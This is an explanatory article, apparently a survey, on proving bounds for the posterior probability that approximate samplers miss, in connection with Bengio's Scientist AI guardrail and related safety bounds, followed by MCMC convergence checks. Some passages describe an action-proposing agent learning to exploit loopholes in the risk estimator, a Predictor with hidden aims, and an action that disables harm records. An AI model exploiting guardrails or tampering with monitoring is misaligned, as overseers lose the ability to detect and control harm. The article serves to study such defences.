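# Certifying how much posterior probability an approximate sampler has missed

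## Posteriors, evidence and samplers that miss part of the probability

Bayesian inference is a method for weighing rival explanations of some data. It starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that explanation, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. In science and AI, there are usually far too many explanations to do this for every one, so people use an approximate sampler, a program that searches through the explanations and returns a collection of probable ones. The collection doesn't show how much probability belongs to the explanations the program never reached. Certifying this missed probability means proving an upper bound on it. This matters most when the sampler's output decides whether an AI system may act, because one missing explanation can make a dangerous action look safe.

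### Four theories about a software patch

A theory is one candidate explanation of the data; many authors call it a "hypothesis" or "world model". It must be definite enough to assign a probability to any observation and to harm. Suppose a company's servers have gone down several times and an AI system proposes a software patch. Harm here means that the patch takes the whole service offline. The table lists four theories of the past failures, with invented numbers.

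| Theory of the failures | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability that the patch does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty hardware | 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.00060 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B: overload at busy hours | 0.30 | 0.0010 | 0.00030 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| C: operators' mistakes | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| D: a hidden dependency that the patch would break | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
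| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00100 | 1.00 | |

The prior is a theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data, here the exact record of failures. Likelihoods are small because any detailed record is improbable in advance, and only their relative sizes matter. Multiply prior by likelihood, add up the products, and the total is the evidence, written Z (textbooks also call it the marginal likelihood). Dividing each product by Z gives the posterior, the probability of each theory in the light of the data:

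posterior of T = (prior of T × likelihood of T) / Z, where Z is the sum of prior × likelihood over all theories.

The probability that the patch does harm is the average of the last column weighted by the posterior, which is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.019. If the company allows only actions whose probability of harm is below 0.01, it should refuse the patch.

Suppose a sampler finds A, B and C but misses D. It rescales the three posteriors to 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08, averages their predictions and returns 0.001. The patch goes ahead on an estimate that is too low by a factor of nineteen. Nothing in the output looks wrong, since the three probabilities add up to one and each theory fits the data reasonably well. A longer search among the same three theories only makes the estimate of 0.001 more stable.

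### Why nobody can add up the evidence

Adding four products is easy, but realistic problems can have far too many to add. For example, causal graphs are diagrams in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 graphs without loops, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 130 years to finish the sum. Twenty variables allow about 2.3 × 10^72. If the theories contain adjustable numbers, the sum becomes an integral, which is no easier to compute. A grid of ten values for each of a hundred such numbers has 10^100 points.

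In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio lets a theory be any computer program and gives a program L bits long a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the prior, so simpler theories start out more probable, but the set of possible theories is infinite.

The total, Z, is hard to compute. The product of prior and likelihood for a single theory is often easy to calculate, and samplers use the fact that the ratio of two theories' posteriors depends only on their two products, because Z cancels.

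### What samplers do instead

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps one current theory, proposes a change to it, and compares the products of the two theories. In the simplest version, it always accepts a theory with a higher product, and accepts one with a lower product with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the current one. From A, it accepts a proposed move to B half the time and to D one time in thirty. If it runs for long enough, the chain spends 60% of its time on A and 2% on D, which are their posterior probabilities.

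"Long enough" can mean a very large number of steps. Suppose that no single change turns A into D, and that the theories halfway between them explain the data so badly that their products are a billion times smaller than A's. A chain that starts at A accepts a proposed first step toward D about once in a billion tries, so in ten million steps it has roughly a 1% chance of taking that step. D is then a separate mode, a region of high posterior probability cut off from the others by regions of low probability.

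Importance sampling avoids the walk by drawing theories from some easier distribution. The program gives each draw a weight, which is the theory's product divided by the probability of drawing it. The average weight is an estimate of Z that is correct on average, provided that the easier distribution can produce every theory with a non-zero product. But the estimate from a single run can be far off. If the program draws D once in a million times, a run of a thousand draws misses D with probability 99.9% and puts Z slightly too low. In the rare run that includes D, that draw has a weight of 20 and makes the estimate of Z about twenty times too high. Annealed importance sampling, which moves samples from prior to posterior through many intermediate distributions, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

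A trained or "amortised" sampler is a neural network that learns to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Training takes a lot of computation, but each draw afterwards takes little. Bengio prefers amortised samplers to MCMC because a network can exploit regularities among theories, and because a larger network or longer training improves the approximation without new data.

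Such a network can go wrong in several ways. It may include false theories that the data rule out, which tends to make a safety system too cautious. One can catch this error by drawing theories from the network and checking them against the data. It may also get the probabilities of the right theories slightly wrong, which produces measurable training error. Finally, it may miss a mode, which Bengio singles out as the really serious danger. The network then gives the missing theory a tiny probability and almost never draws it, so it almost never produces the training error that would correct the mistake.

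### Missed mass, and the difference between a guess and a proof

Call the theories that the sampler has found the explored set, S. The missed mass, m, is the posterior probability of everything outside S. If Z_S stands for the sum of prior × likelihood over S alone, then

m = 1 − Z_S / Z.

In the example, Z_S is 0.00098, Z is 0.001, and m is 0.02. The program has computed Z_S exactly, product by product, but it does not have Z. People use samplers because Z is hard to compute.

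There are several ways to deal with m, and they are easily confused. One is to estimate it, for example by using the fraction of recent draws that produced a theory not seen before. If the chain is stuck among A, B and C, that fraction falls to zero, so the estimate of m is zero even though its true value is still 2%.

An analyst can also run a diagnostic, a check that can reveal a sampling failure but cannot rule one out. For example, the analyst might start four chains from different theories. If one settles on D while the others stay near A, the sampling has clearly gone wrong. But four chains that agree may all have missed the same theory.

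A certificate is a computed bound with a proof, for instance "m is at most 0.001, except with probability 1%, if the following assumptions hold". Anyone who doubts it can check the proof or question the assumptions, so a proved figure of 2% means something quite different from a guess of 2%. A sound certificate isn't necessarily useful, since "m is at most 1" is also sound. The hard part is finding a sound bound that is small enough to change a decision.

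### Who needs such a certificate

A scientist comparing models can often rely on an estimate and a few diagnostics, because colleagues may find the missing theory later. A system that approves actions immediately can't rely on later correction.

The clearest use for certifying missed probability is in the "Scientist AI" that Bengio proposes. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it predicts what would happen and has no goals that its predictions serve. Other AI systems propose actions, and the Scientist AI estimates the harm. In Bengio's early version, the system searches for a theory whose posterior probability, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds a threshold, and rejects the action if it finds one. Theory D scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, above the limit of 0.01, so the rule blocks the patch if the search finds D and allows it otherwise. Bengio writes that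 the confidence one may have after an unsuccessful search depends on the quality of the approximation.

He suggests drawing theories from a more exploratory generator as well as from the trained network. He also suggests making the theories readable and feeding in those that people have already written down, so that the system misses only what humans also miss. Both remedies should reduce m, but neither yields a number for it, and the second doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has yet described.

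Bengio's later post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, summarises theorems that bound harm under the unknown true theory. They do this by searching for a cautious theory, the one that predicts the most harm among those still plausible given the data. The accompanying experiments used toy settings where exact Bayesian calculation is possible. The open problems he lists include estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting conservatively for the errors of a learned estimator.

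### The Scientist AI programme in 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026), though that article is rather promotional.

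*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, summer 2026) gives the fullest technical account. It describes a "Predictor" that takes a statement and a context and approximates the posterior probability that the statement is true. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over explanations proposed by a second trained model, the "Explainer". Averaging over more proposals makes the answer less variable, but it cannot account for explanations that the Explainer never proposes.

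A guardrail surrounds the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer causes harm, and the system returns "noprediction". *AI Safety* (2026), a September summary of the design, applies the same idea to actions such as deploying a software patch, which may go ahead, wait for further checks or human approval, or be replaced by a safer fallback.

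The rule in the technical paper is relative, unlike the fixed limit of 0.01 in the patch example. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) if the system releases its output with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the output when the first exceeds the second by at least a set threshold. Suppose that without the patch the chance of an outage is 0.001 under all four theories. With D included, the patch multiplies the odds of harm by about 19, an excess of 2.96 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, a factor of about 2.72). With D missing, the excess is zero. With a threshold of 1 nat, the guardrail would stop the patch in the first case and pass it in the second, so the relative rule fails in the same way as the fixed limit when a theory is missing.

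The paper's main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a Predictor with hidden aims. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, as judged by the exact posterior. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of them among randomly initialised Predictors with similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, and say that neither is directly computable in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the theorem a formal case resting on assumptions, and lists "one-off honest mistakes" among the things the result does not cover.

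Missing theory D is an honest mistake, but it makes the harm estimate too low on every question D bears on. These shared errors matter for the intuition behind the theorem. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot with 10,000 safety-critical turns, and suppose that 1% of Predictors make any given error in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 10^(−20000). This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Still, if one missing theory governs all 10,000 turns, it could produce all the errors together, with the same probability that training misses that theory.

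Bengio and colleagues address accuracy under imperfect inference mainly in the limit of unlimited computing power. They assume that, over the distribution of questions met in use, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior as computing power grows. Confident answers that disagree with the posterior therefore become vanishingly rare. The patch is an example of such an answer: the Predictor's estimate is below 0.005 while the posterior probability is above 0.01. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some questions with such answers may remain after any finite amount of training.

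For those they recommend conservative margins, and abstention when uncertainty is large. But setting a margin requires a bound on the approximation error, and the error in the patch example is 0.018. Subtracting that from a limit of 0.01 gives a negative threshold, so no action could pass. Using a smaller margin would require showing that the error is smaller in the case at hand. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying this computational uncertainty to future work, along with an error estimator that would let the guardrail adjust its threshold.

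## How little may be missed before a bound on harm fails

How much posterior probability a sampler may miss depends on how the guardrail uses the theories it has. If the guardrail averages their predictions, missing 1% of the posterior changes the estimated probability of harm by at most 0.01. If it looks for the most harmful theory that the data leave plausible, missing a single theory with a posterior of one in a hundred million can invalidate the answer. It therefore makes sense to set the tolerance before choosing a certification method, because a method that can only prove that less than 1% of the posterior is missing is adequate for many averages but not for the search.

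Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved the main bounds that rely on such a search. They presented the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They picture a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong because the right member may be in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper bound, because it can't be lower than the right member's estimate. But if the committee is large enough, every action will have some member who predicts disaster. The mathematics concerns how to dismiss members whose theories fit the data badly without dismissing the right one.

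### Bounds for a guardrail that knows the whole posterior

The easiest case is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same true distribution. If the true theory has a positive prior probability and no two theories define the same distribution, the true theory's posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that from some number N of observations onwards, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. For the software patch, the guardrail picks theory D and returns 0.9.

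Nobody knows N. On average, each observation raises the log ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by a fixed amount, which measures how much better the true theory predicts the data. Suppose D is true and theory A starts with 30 times D's posterior, a lead of 3.4 nats. If each day of records favours D by 0.01 nats on average, D's posterior will take about 340 days to equal A's. The i.i.d. assumption also fails as soon as the system's actions influence what it observes next, and a patch to the servers influences later failures.

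For data of any other kind, Bengio and colleagues work with the reciprocal of the truth's posterior. Write p* for the prior probability of the true theory, so that the reciprocal starts at 1/p*. It can go up or down with each observation, but its expected value never rises. After an observation z, the reciprocal is

(sum over all theories of posterior × probability of z) / (posterior of the truth × probability of z under the truth).

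The expected value is the sum, over every possible z, of this times the probability of z under the truth. The truth's probability of z cancels. Each theory's probabilities for the possible observations add up to one, so only the old reciprocal remains.

By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity whose expected value never rises has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price: if the price had more than a δ probability of multiplying by 1/δ, you could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δp*, where p* is its prior, however much data arrives. If D is true and its prior is 0.04, a δ of 0.01 gives a floor of 0.0004.

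No general proof can raise this floor much. For example, two theories might differ only about the first observation, to which the rival assigns a probability of 100% and the true theory assigns 1%. That observation occurs in one run out of a hundred, and a true theory that started with probability 0.04 then drops to about 0.0004. It stays there because the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

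The floor leads directly to a bound on harm:

harm under the truth ≤ (largest posterior × harm among all theories) / (δp*).

The true theory is one of the candidates, and its posterior is at least δp*, so the right-hand side can't be too small, though it can easily be too large. In the patch example it is 0.018/0.0004 = 45, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Even without D, theory A alone gives 1.5. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound and acknowledge that the division can push it far above 1.

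The stronger bound uses a set of plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior and includes a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δp*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the truth at every point in time, and the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In the patch example, α = 0.05 drops theory D and gives a bound of 0.001, while α = 0.0003 keeps all four theories and gives 0.9. If D is true, only the smaller α meets the condition. The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so it does not add up across decisions.

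### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. Each pull added random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists was a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. The agent updated its posterior after every pull and favoured arms with a high expected reward.

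The bandit exploded when a single reward exceeded a threshold, and an explosion counted as harm. The experimenters set the threshold near the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms that earned most were also the most likely to cause an explosion. They meant this to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode ended with an explosion or after 25 pulls.

Four guardrails each forbade any arm whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a limit C. One used the posterior average, one the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result, and one the plausible set. The fourth used the true theory, which would not normally be available. If a guardrail forbade every arm, the episode ended.

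Over 10,000 episodes, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α, although its assumptions were false here because the agent's choices affected the data and different hidden lists could amount to the same theory. Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent often died at C = 0.1. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%. A per-action limit therefore has to account for the number of actions, however accurate the posterior is.

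The experimenters also checked how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, this time with arms chosen at random and no rejections or deaths. With a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 1,024α. This is about 99% for α = 0.00001, but for α = 0.001 the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. For larger α, the observed success rate was far above the guarantee because of the less dangerous arms, where an overestimate matters little. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

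With only 1,024 theories, the program could compute the posterior exactly, so m was zero throughout. The underestimates came entirely from choosing α too large. A sampler that misses theories adds another error, which a good average score across all actions could also hide.

### What missing theories do to an average

Suppose now that the sampler has found only the explored set S. The posterior average of harm over all theories is

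(1 − m) × (average over S) + m × (average over the missing theories).

The probability of harm under the missing theories can't be above 1, so the true average exceeds the average over S by at most m. For the patch, the average over A, B and C is 0.001. To show that the true average is below the limit of 0.01, the company needs to prove that m is below about 0.009. The actual m is 0.02, so no valid certificate could show this, and the company would have to delay the patch.

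A relative rule, like the Scientist AI's limit on the increase in log-odds, can be stricter. In the worst case, the missing theories predict that harm is certain with the patch and impossible without it. With a baseline risk of 0.001 and a threshold of 1 nat, m must then stay below about 0.0017. The largest tolerable m shrinks in proportion to the baseline risk, so for a catastrophe with a baseline risk of one in a million, it is about 1.7 in a million.

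Large stakes also reduce how much of the posterior can safely be missed. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. That value is a posterior average over a range of width L + 1, so a sampler that misses a fraction m of the posterior can overestimate it by as much as m(L + 1). With L = 1,000, missing 0.1% of the posterior could make a value of −1 look like about 0, and the agent would carry on without the mentor.

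These tolerances are strict but may be achievable. However, they apply to a bound on the posterior average, which can differ from the real probability of harm. The full posterior average for the patch is 0.019, but if theory D is true, the real probability of an outage is 0.9. Someone who trusts the prior may reasonably act on 0.019, but someone who wants a bound that holds whichever theory is true has to use the cautious rules, where the tolerance is far smaller.

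### What missing theories do to the cautious bounds

Once the truth has more than half the posterior, the i.i.d. bound tolerates any missed mass m below one half, because the sampler must then have found the truth and the proof works just as well over the explored set. But using this tolerance requires knowing that the truth has passed one half, which is the same problem as not knowing N.

In the weak bound, an unfound theory has a posterior of at most m and predicts harm with probability at most 1, so it can contribute up to m/(δp*). With D missing from the patch example, that is 0.02/0.0004 = 50. To certify a harm probability below 0.01 with this bound, m must be below 0.01 × δp*. For the theories that the sampler has found, dividing their products by Z_S instead of Z makes their posteriors slightly too large, which errs on the safe side.

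The plausible-set bound depends only on ratios of posteriors, so the program doesn't need the normalizing constant Z. For the same reason, it can rule out some theories by their likelihoods alone. Missing theories can't remove a found theory from the set, because leaving them out makes the totals smaller, and each found theory then passes the test at least as easily.

The danger is that the sampler never found the true theory at all. In that case the truth's whole posterior is part of the missed mass, so it is at most m. But the truth's posterior is at least δp*, with probability at least 1 − δ. Both can't hold if

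m < δp*.

A certificate of this inequality therefore shows that the explored set contains the truth, so the bound on harm holds using only the theories the sampler found. If the certificate can fail, its probability of failure adds to δ. These probabilities accumulate over time, because new data change the posterior and each decision needs a new value of m. If each certificate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a thousand decisions add a risk of up to 1%.

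The condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. If every plausible theory found so far predicts harm below the limit, the guardrail makes a dangerous mistake only if the sampler has missed the true theory and that theory predicts harm above the limit. So it is enough to show that the missed theories that predict too much harm from the action have a combined posterior below δp*. This could be much easier for a routine action that few theories predict to be dangerous.

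### The tolerance for longer theories

If the prior halves with every bit of a theory's length, a true theory of 20 bits has a prior of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. With δ = 0.01, the tolerance for m is then about 10^(−8). Even a perfect sampler would produce a theory with that posterior only about once in a hundred million draws. The table covers longer theories.

| Length of the true theory | Prior probability p* | Tolerance for m with δ = 0.01 |
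|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 9.8 × 10^(−4) | 9.8 × 10^(−6) |
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10^(−7) | 9.5 × 10^(−9) |
| 50 bits | 8.9 × 10^(−16) | 8.9 × 10^(−18) |
| 100 bits | 7.9 × 10^(−31) | 7.9 × 10^(−33) |
| 1,000 bits | 9.3 × 10^(−302) | 9.3 × 10^(−304) |

Twenty bits is two and a half characters of ordinary text, and 1,000 bits is 125 characters. A theory with a hundred adjustable numbers, each written to three digits, needs about 1,000 bits for the numbers alone. Even 50 bits causes a practical problem, because double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 8.9 × 10^(−18) to exactly 1. Accepting a larger δ hardly helps, since going from 1% to 10% has the same effect as shortening the theory by only 3.3 bits.

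The same product appears in an older paper, Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It describes an agent that keeps the most probable world models until they cover a share β of the posterior, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, such as a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × p*). Here 1 − β is the share of the posterior that the agent leaves out on purpose, and it has the same effect on the bound as m. The factor c is the prior probability of a world just like the real one except that rewards drop to zero forever once the event happens, divided by the prior probability of the real world. If describing the event takes ten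 extra bits, c is about 1/1,000, and the tolerance for a 20-bit truth falls from 10^(−8) to 10^(−11).

Cohen and Hutter think the factor p* is less serious than it looks. The agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time and then treat its posterior as a new prior, in which the truth might have a large weight. If that weight reached one half, the tolerance would rise from 10^(−8) to 0.005. This is the most promising way to loosen the requirement, but it requires showing that the truth has reached one half without knowing which theory is true. Watching the mentor also doesn't reduce the posterior share of rival theories that agree with the truth about everything the mentor does and disagree only about actions nobody has tried. These are often the theories a guardrail is meant to deal with.

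Counting equivalent theories together also helps. Many programs make exactly the same predictions, and the proofs still hold if one treats them as a single theory, summing both their priors and their posteriors. The propositions don't cover theories that are only nearly right, even though their predictions of harm may be close enough for any practical purpose.

Not every guarantee depends so heavily on p*. In Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how far their agent falls short of its best mentor, the prior weight of the truth appears only as ln(1/p*). Going from 20 bits to 1,000 bits raises that term from 14 to 693, but divides the tolerance for m by about 10^295. Ebtekar and Cohen describe their safety bound as tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. But their agent uses an exact mixture over all its models, which no computer can calculate for the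 universal prior they have in mind, and the effect of an approximate sampler on the guarantee is a separate question.

### Estimating, searching and correcting for errors

Three of the open problems that Bengio and colleagues list concern the sampler. They suggest estimating the posterior with amortised samplers, with MCMC as a complement, and find work on causal graphs and language models encouraging. That work makes it plausible that a network can find many good theories, but it doesn't prove that m is below 10^(−8).

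Finding a cautious theory at the moment of decision is a further problem. They suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which exaggerates the differences in score so that the draws concentrate on the best candidates. Scoring theories by posterior times harm can help a great deal. A sampler that drew the four patch theories in proportion to this product would pick D about 95% of the time, compared with 2% under the posterior, but it would still have to reach D first.

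The plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, as Bengio and colleagues point out. With α just below 9.5 × 10^(−9) and a leading theory whose posterior is 0.6, their formula allows the set to contain up to about 54 million theories. The guardrail needs the highest harm estimate among all of them for every action it checks.

They also ask how to correct conservatively for the errors of a learned predictor. If a network estimates the relative weight of every theory to within a factor of 10, the comparison between one theory and a total can be wrong by a factor of at most 100. Dividing α by 100 therefore restores the guarantee, but it makes the set larger and causes more false alarms. No correction of this kind works for a theory that the network never produces.

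Their deeper worry is that the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. If it does, the actions that reach the guardrail are no longer typical. A missing theory that matters for one action in a million could matter for most of the actions the agent proposes, because those are the dangerous actions that the guardrail lets through. A limit on average error would give little protection against this. The condition m < δp* doesn't depend on which action the agent proposes, which is a good reason to want it even though it is demanding.

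### Assumptions that no value of m can check

All of these guarantees assume that the true theory has positive prior probability. Missed mass measures only what the sampler overlooked among the theories in the prior, so a sampler can list every one of them, achieve m = 0, and still have no valid bound on harm if the true theory is not in the prior.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. The prior contains only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount, so the truth has a prior of zero. The posterior never settles, but swings between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other. If the two theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, the odds between them after 10,000 flips are typically around 10^17 to one. Someone looking at the posterior at that moment would see no sign that anything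 was wrong.

In the i.i.d. case, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but "closest" refers to their predictions of the observed data. A theory can match the record of past outages better than any other and be badly wrong about a patch that nobody has installed yet.

This is a long-standing objection to Bayesian approaches to alignment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an alternative theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, discusses it under the name "non-realizability". One reason to doubt the assumption is that the world contains the computer running the guardrail, so a complete theory of the world would have to describe that computer and its theories. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that modelling is harder when the predictor is part of the world, and they add variables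 for its deployed predictions to address this.

They nevertheless keep the assumption, and openly require the class to contain at least one correct causal model. They defend this by arguing that the class is extremely broad, since it allows natural language, mathematics and programs of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. Cohen and Hutter similarly call the assumption innocuous for a sufficiently large class of computable models, but admit they can't ensure that anyone can compute the posterior for a class that large.

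This is a reasonable defence of p* being above zero, but the tolerance depends on how large p* is. Each extension of the language makes it more likely to include the true theory and also spreads the prior over more theories. If a designer allows programs of any length to avoid the objection, the true theory may be 1,000 bits long and the tolerance 10^(−303). With a short list of theories written by experts, the tolerance might be 0.001, but the true theory might well be missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial theories, which explain only what matters for the decision, could avoid the need for one theory that gets everything right. They list this as an open problem too.

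The 2026 paper partly avoids this difficulty by measuring safety against the exact posterior rather than the true theory. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems don't settle. This lets the sampler miss much more mass, because a bound on a posterior average can hold when m is a fraction of a percent, while one that relies on the plausible set may need m to be 10^(−8) or much less. However, the guarantee no longer covers a world in which an improbable theory turns out to be true.

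Another assumption is that the data record harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of such data to future work, but they analyse what happens if the records fail. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when the system records harm assign the same probability to all the data. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected. If a patch would switch off the outage monitor as well as the service, the first theory predicts an outage, whereas the second predicts that no outage will be recorded.

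Bengio and colleagues answer that, with a small enough α, the plausible set will probably contain both theories for as long as the records have been accurate. If the right theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the new data will favour the theory about records, perhaps dramatically, and the protection may be gone. So the set has to include the right theory before anything goes wrong, which again requires the sampler to have found it. If the right theory takes ten more bits to write down than its rival, it has about a thousandth of the rival's posterior. If the sampler finds only the rival, that theory will fit every record, and comparing it with the data won't reveal that the right one is missing.

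## Checking whether a sampler has converged

An analyst who wants to know what a sampler has missed would normally start with the standard convergence checks, which take little compute and catch many broken runs. But most of these checks use only the sampler's output, and "m is below 0.009" is a claim about theories that aren't in that output. A few checks also use the formula for prior × likelihood, or draws from another source, and these come closer to bounding m.

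### R-hat: do the chains agree with each other?

The usual first check is R-hat, which dates from 1992 and is the default in most MCMC software. The analyst runs several chains from different starting points and tracks a number along each, such as the logarithm of the current theory's prior × likelihood. If the chains have converged, that number should vary about as much within one chain as in all the chains pooled together.

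Take M chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be N times the variance of the chains' averages. Then

R-hat = √(V / W), where V = (N − 1)/N × W + B/N.

Analysts split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains before computing R-hat, so a single chain that is still drifting also raises R-hat.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that this version of R-hat has serious flaws. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others. Over 1,000 repetitions, R-hat stayed well below 1.1, the usual limit at the time. It also stayed near 1 when they drew the chains from a distribution with infinite variance and shifted one of them.

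Vehtari and colleagues' revised R-hat ranks all the pooled draws, converts the ranks to the corresponding values of a normal distribution, and computes R-hat from those values. It then repeats the calculation on the draws' distances from the median, which detects chains with the same centre but different spreads. The analyst reports the larger result. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using the sample only if R-hat is below 1.01. They say the revised version can also miss a failure to converge.

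R-hat can easily miss a separated mode. Suppose the posterior has two bell-shaped modes whose centres are 8 standard deviations apart. If three chains settle in one mode and the fourth in the other, the plain R-hat is about 3.8, so the problem is obvious. If all four settle in the same mode, R-hat is about 1.00, whether the other mode holds 2% of the posterior or 98%.

Scattering the starting points helps, but four chains can easily miss a mode. If 2% of starting points lead to theory D, there is a 92% chance that all four chains miss it, and it takes 149 chains to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The share of starting points that lead to a mode also isn't a reliable estimate of its posterior probability, because a narrow mode can attract few chains and still hold a large share of the posterior.

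Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) also point out, in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, that the statistics chosen for tracking may be too crude to reveal a failure. In the patch example, the natural quantity to track is the predicted probability of harm, which is 0.001 under theories A, B and C. A sampler that has missed D therefore gives W = 0 and B = 0, and R-hat is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

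Later versions of R-hat are more sensitive. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) computes R-hat at separate quantiles of the distribution and catches some failures that the other versions miss, but still calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

### Effective sample size

Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so 4,000 of them may contain as little information as a few hundred independent draws. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this:

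ESS = N × M / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth with each further step, the sum is 9 and 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Vehtari and colleagues ask for at least 400, since below that even R-hat is unreliable. They also recommend a separate ESS for the 5% and 95% quantiles, where chains often do worse than in the middle.

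Effective sample size (ESS) is calculated from the correlations between the draws the chain actually made. A chain that moves quickly among theories A, B and C therefore has a high ESS however much probability lies elsewhere. This means an ESS of 400 doesn't provide the same assurance as 400 independent draws from the posterior, which would miss a theory with a 2% posterior probability only about once in 3,000 tries.

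When several chains are stuck in different modes, an effective sample size (ESS) estimate that compares the chains is close to the number of modes they have found. An ESS of 2 from thousands of draws is a clear warning that the sampler has not converged. An ESS estimated from only one of those chains can be far too high.

### Stein discrepancies: do the draws fit the formula?

Unlike R-hat and ESS, Stein discrepancies use the posterior itself. They don't need the normalizing constant Z because they rely on the score, which is the slope of the log posterior. Dividing by Z only subtracts a constant from the logarithm, so the slope stays the same.

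In one dimension, let p be the posterior density and f any smooth function for which f × p vanishes at both ends. Then the average over the posterior of

f′(x) + f(x) × (slope of log p at x)

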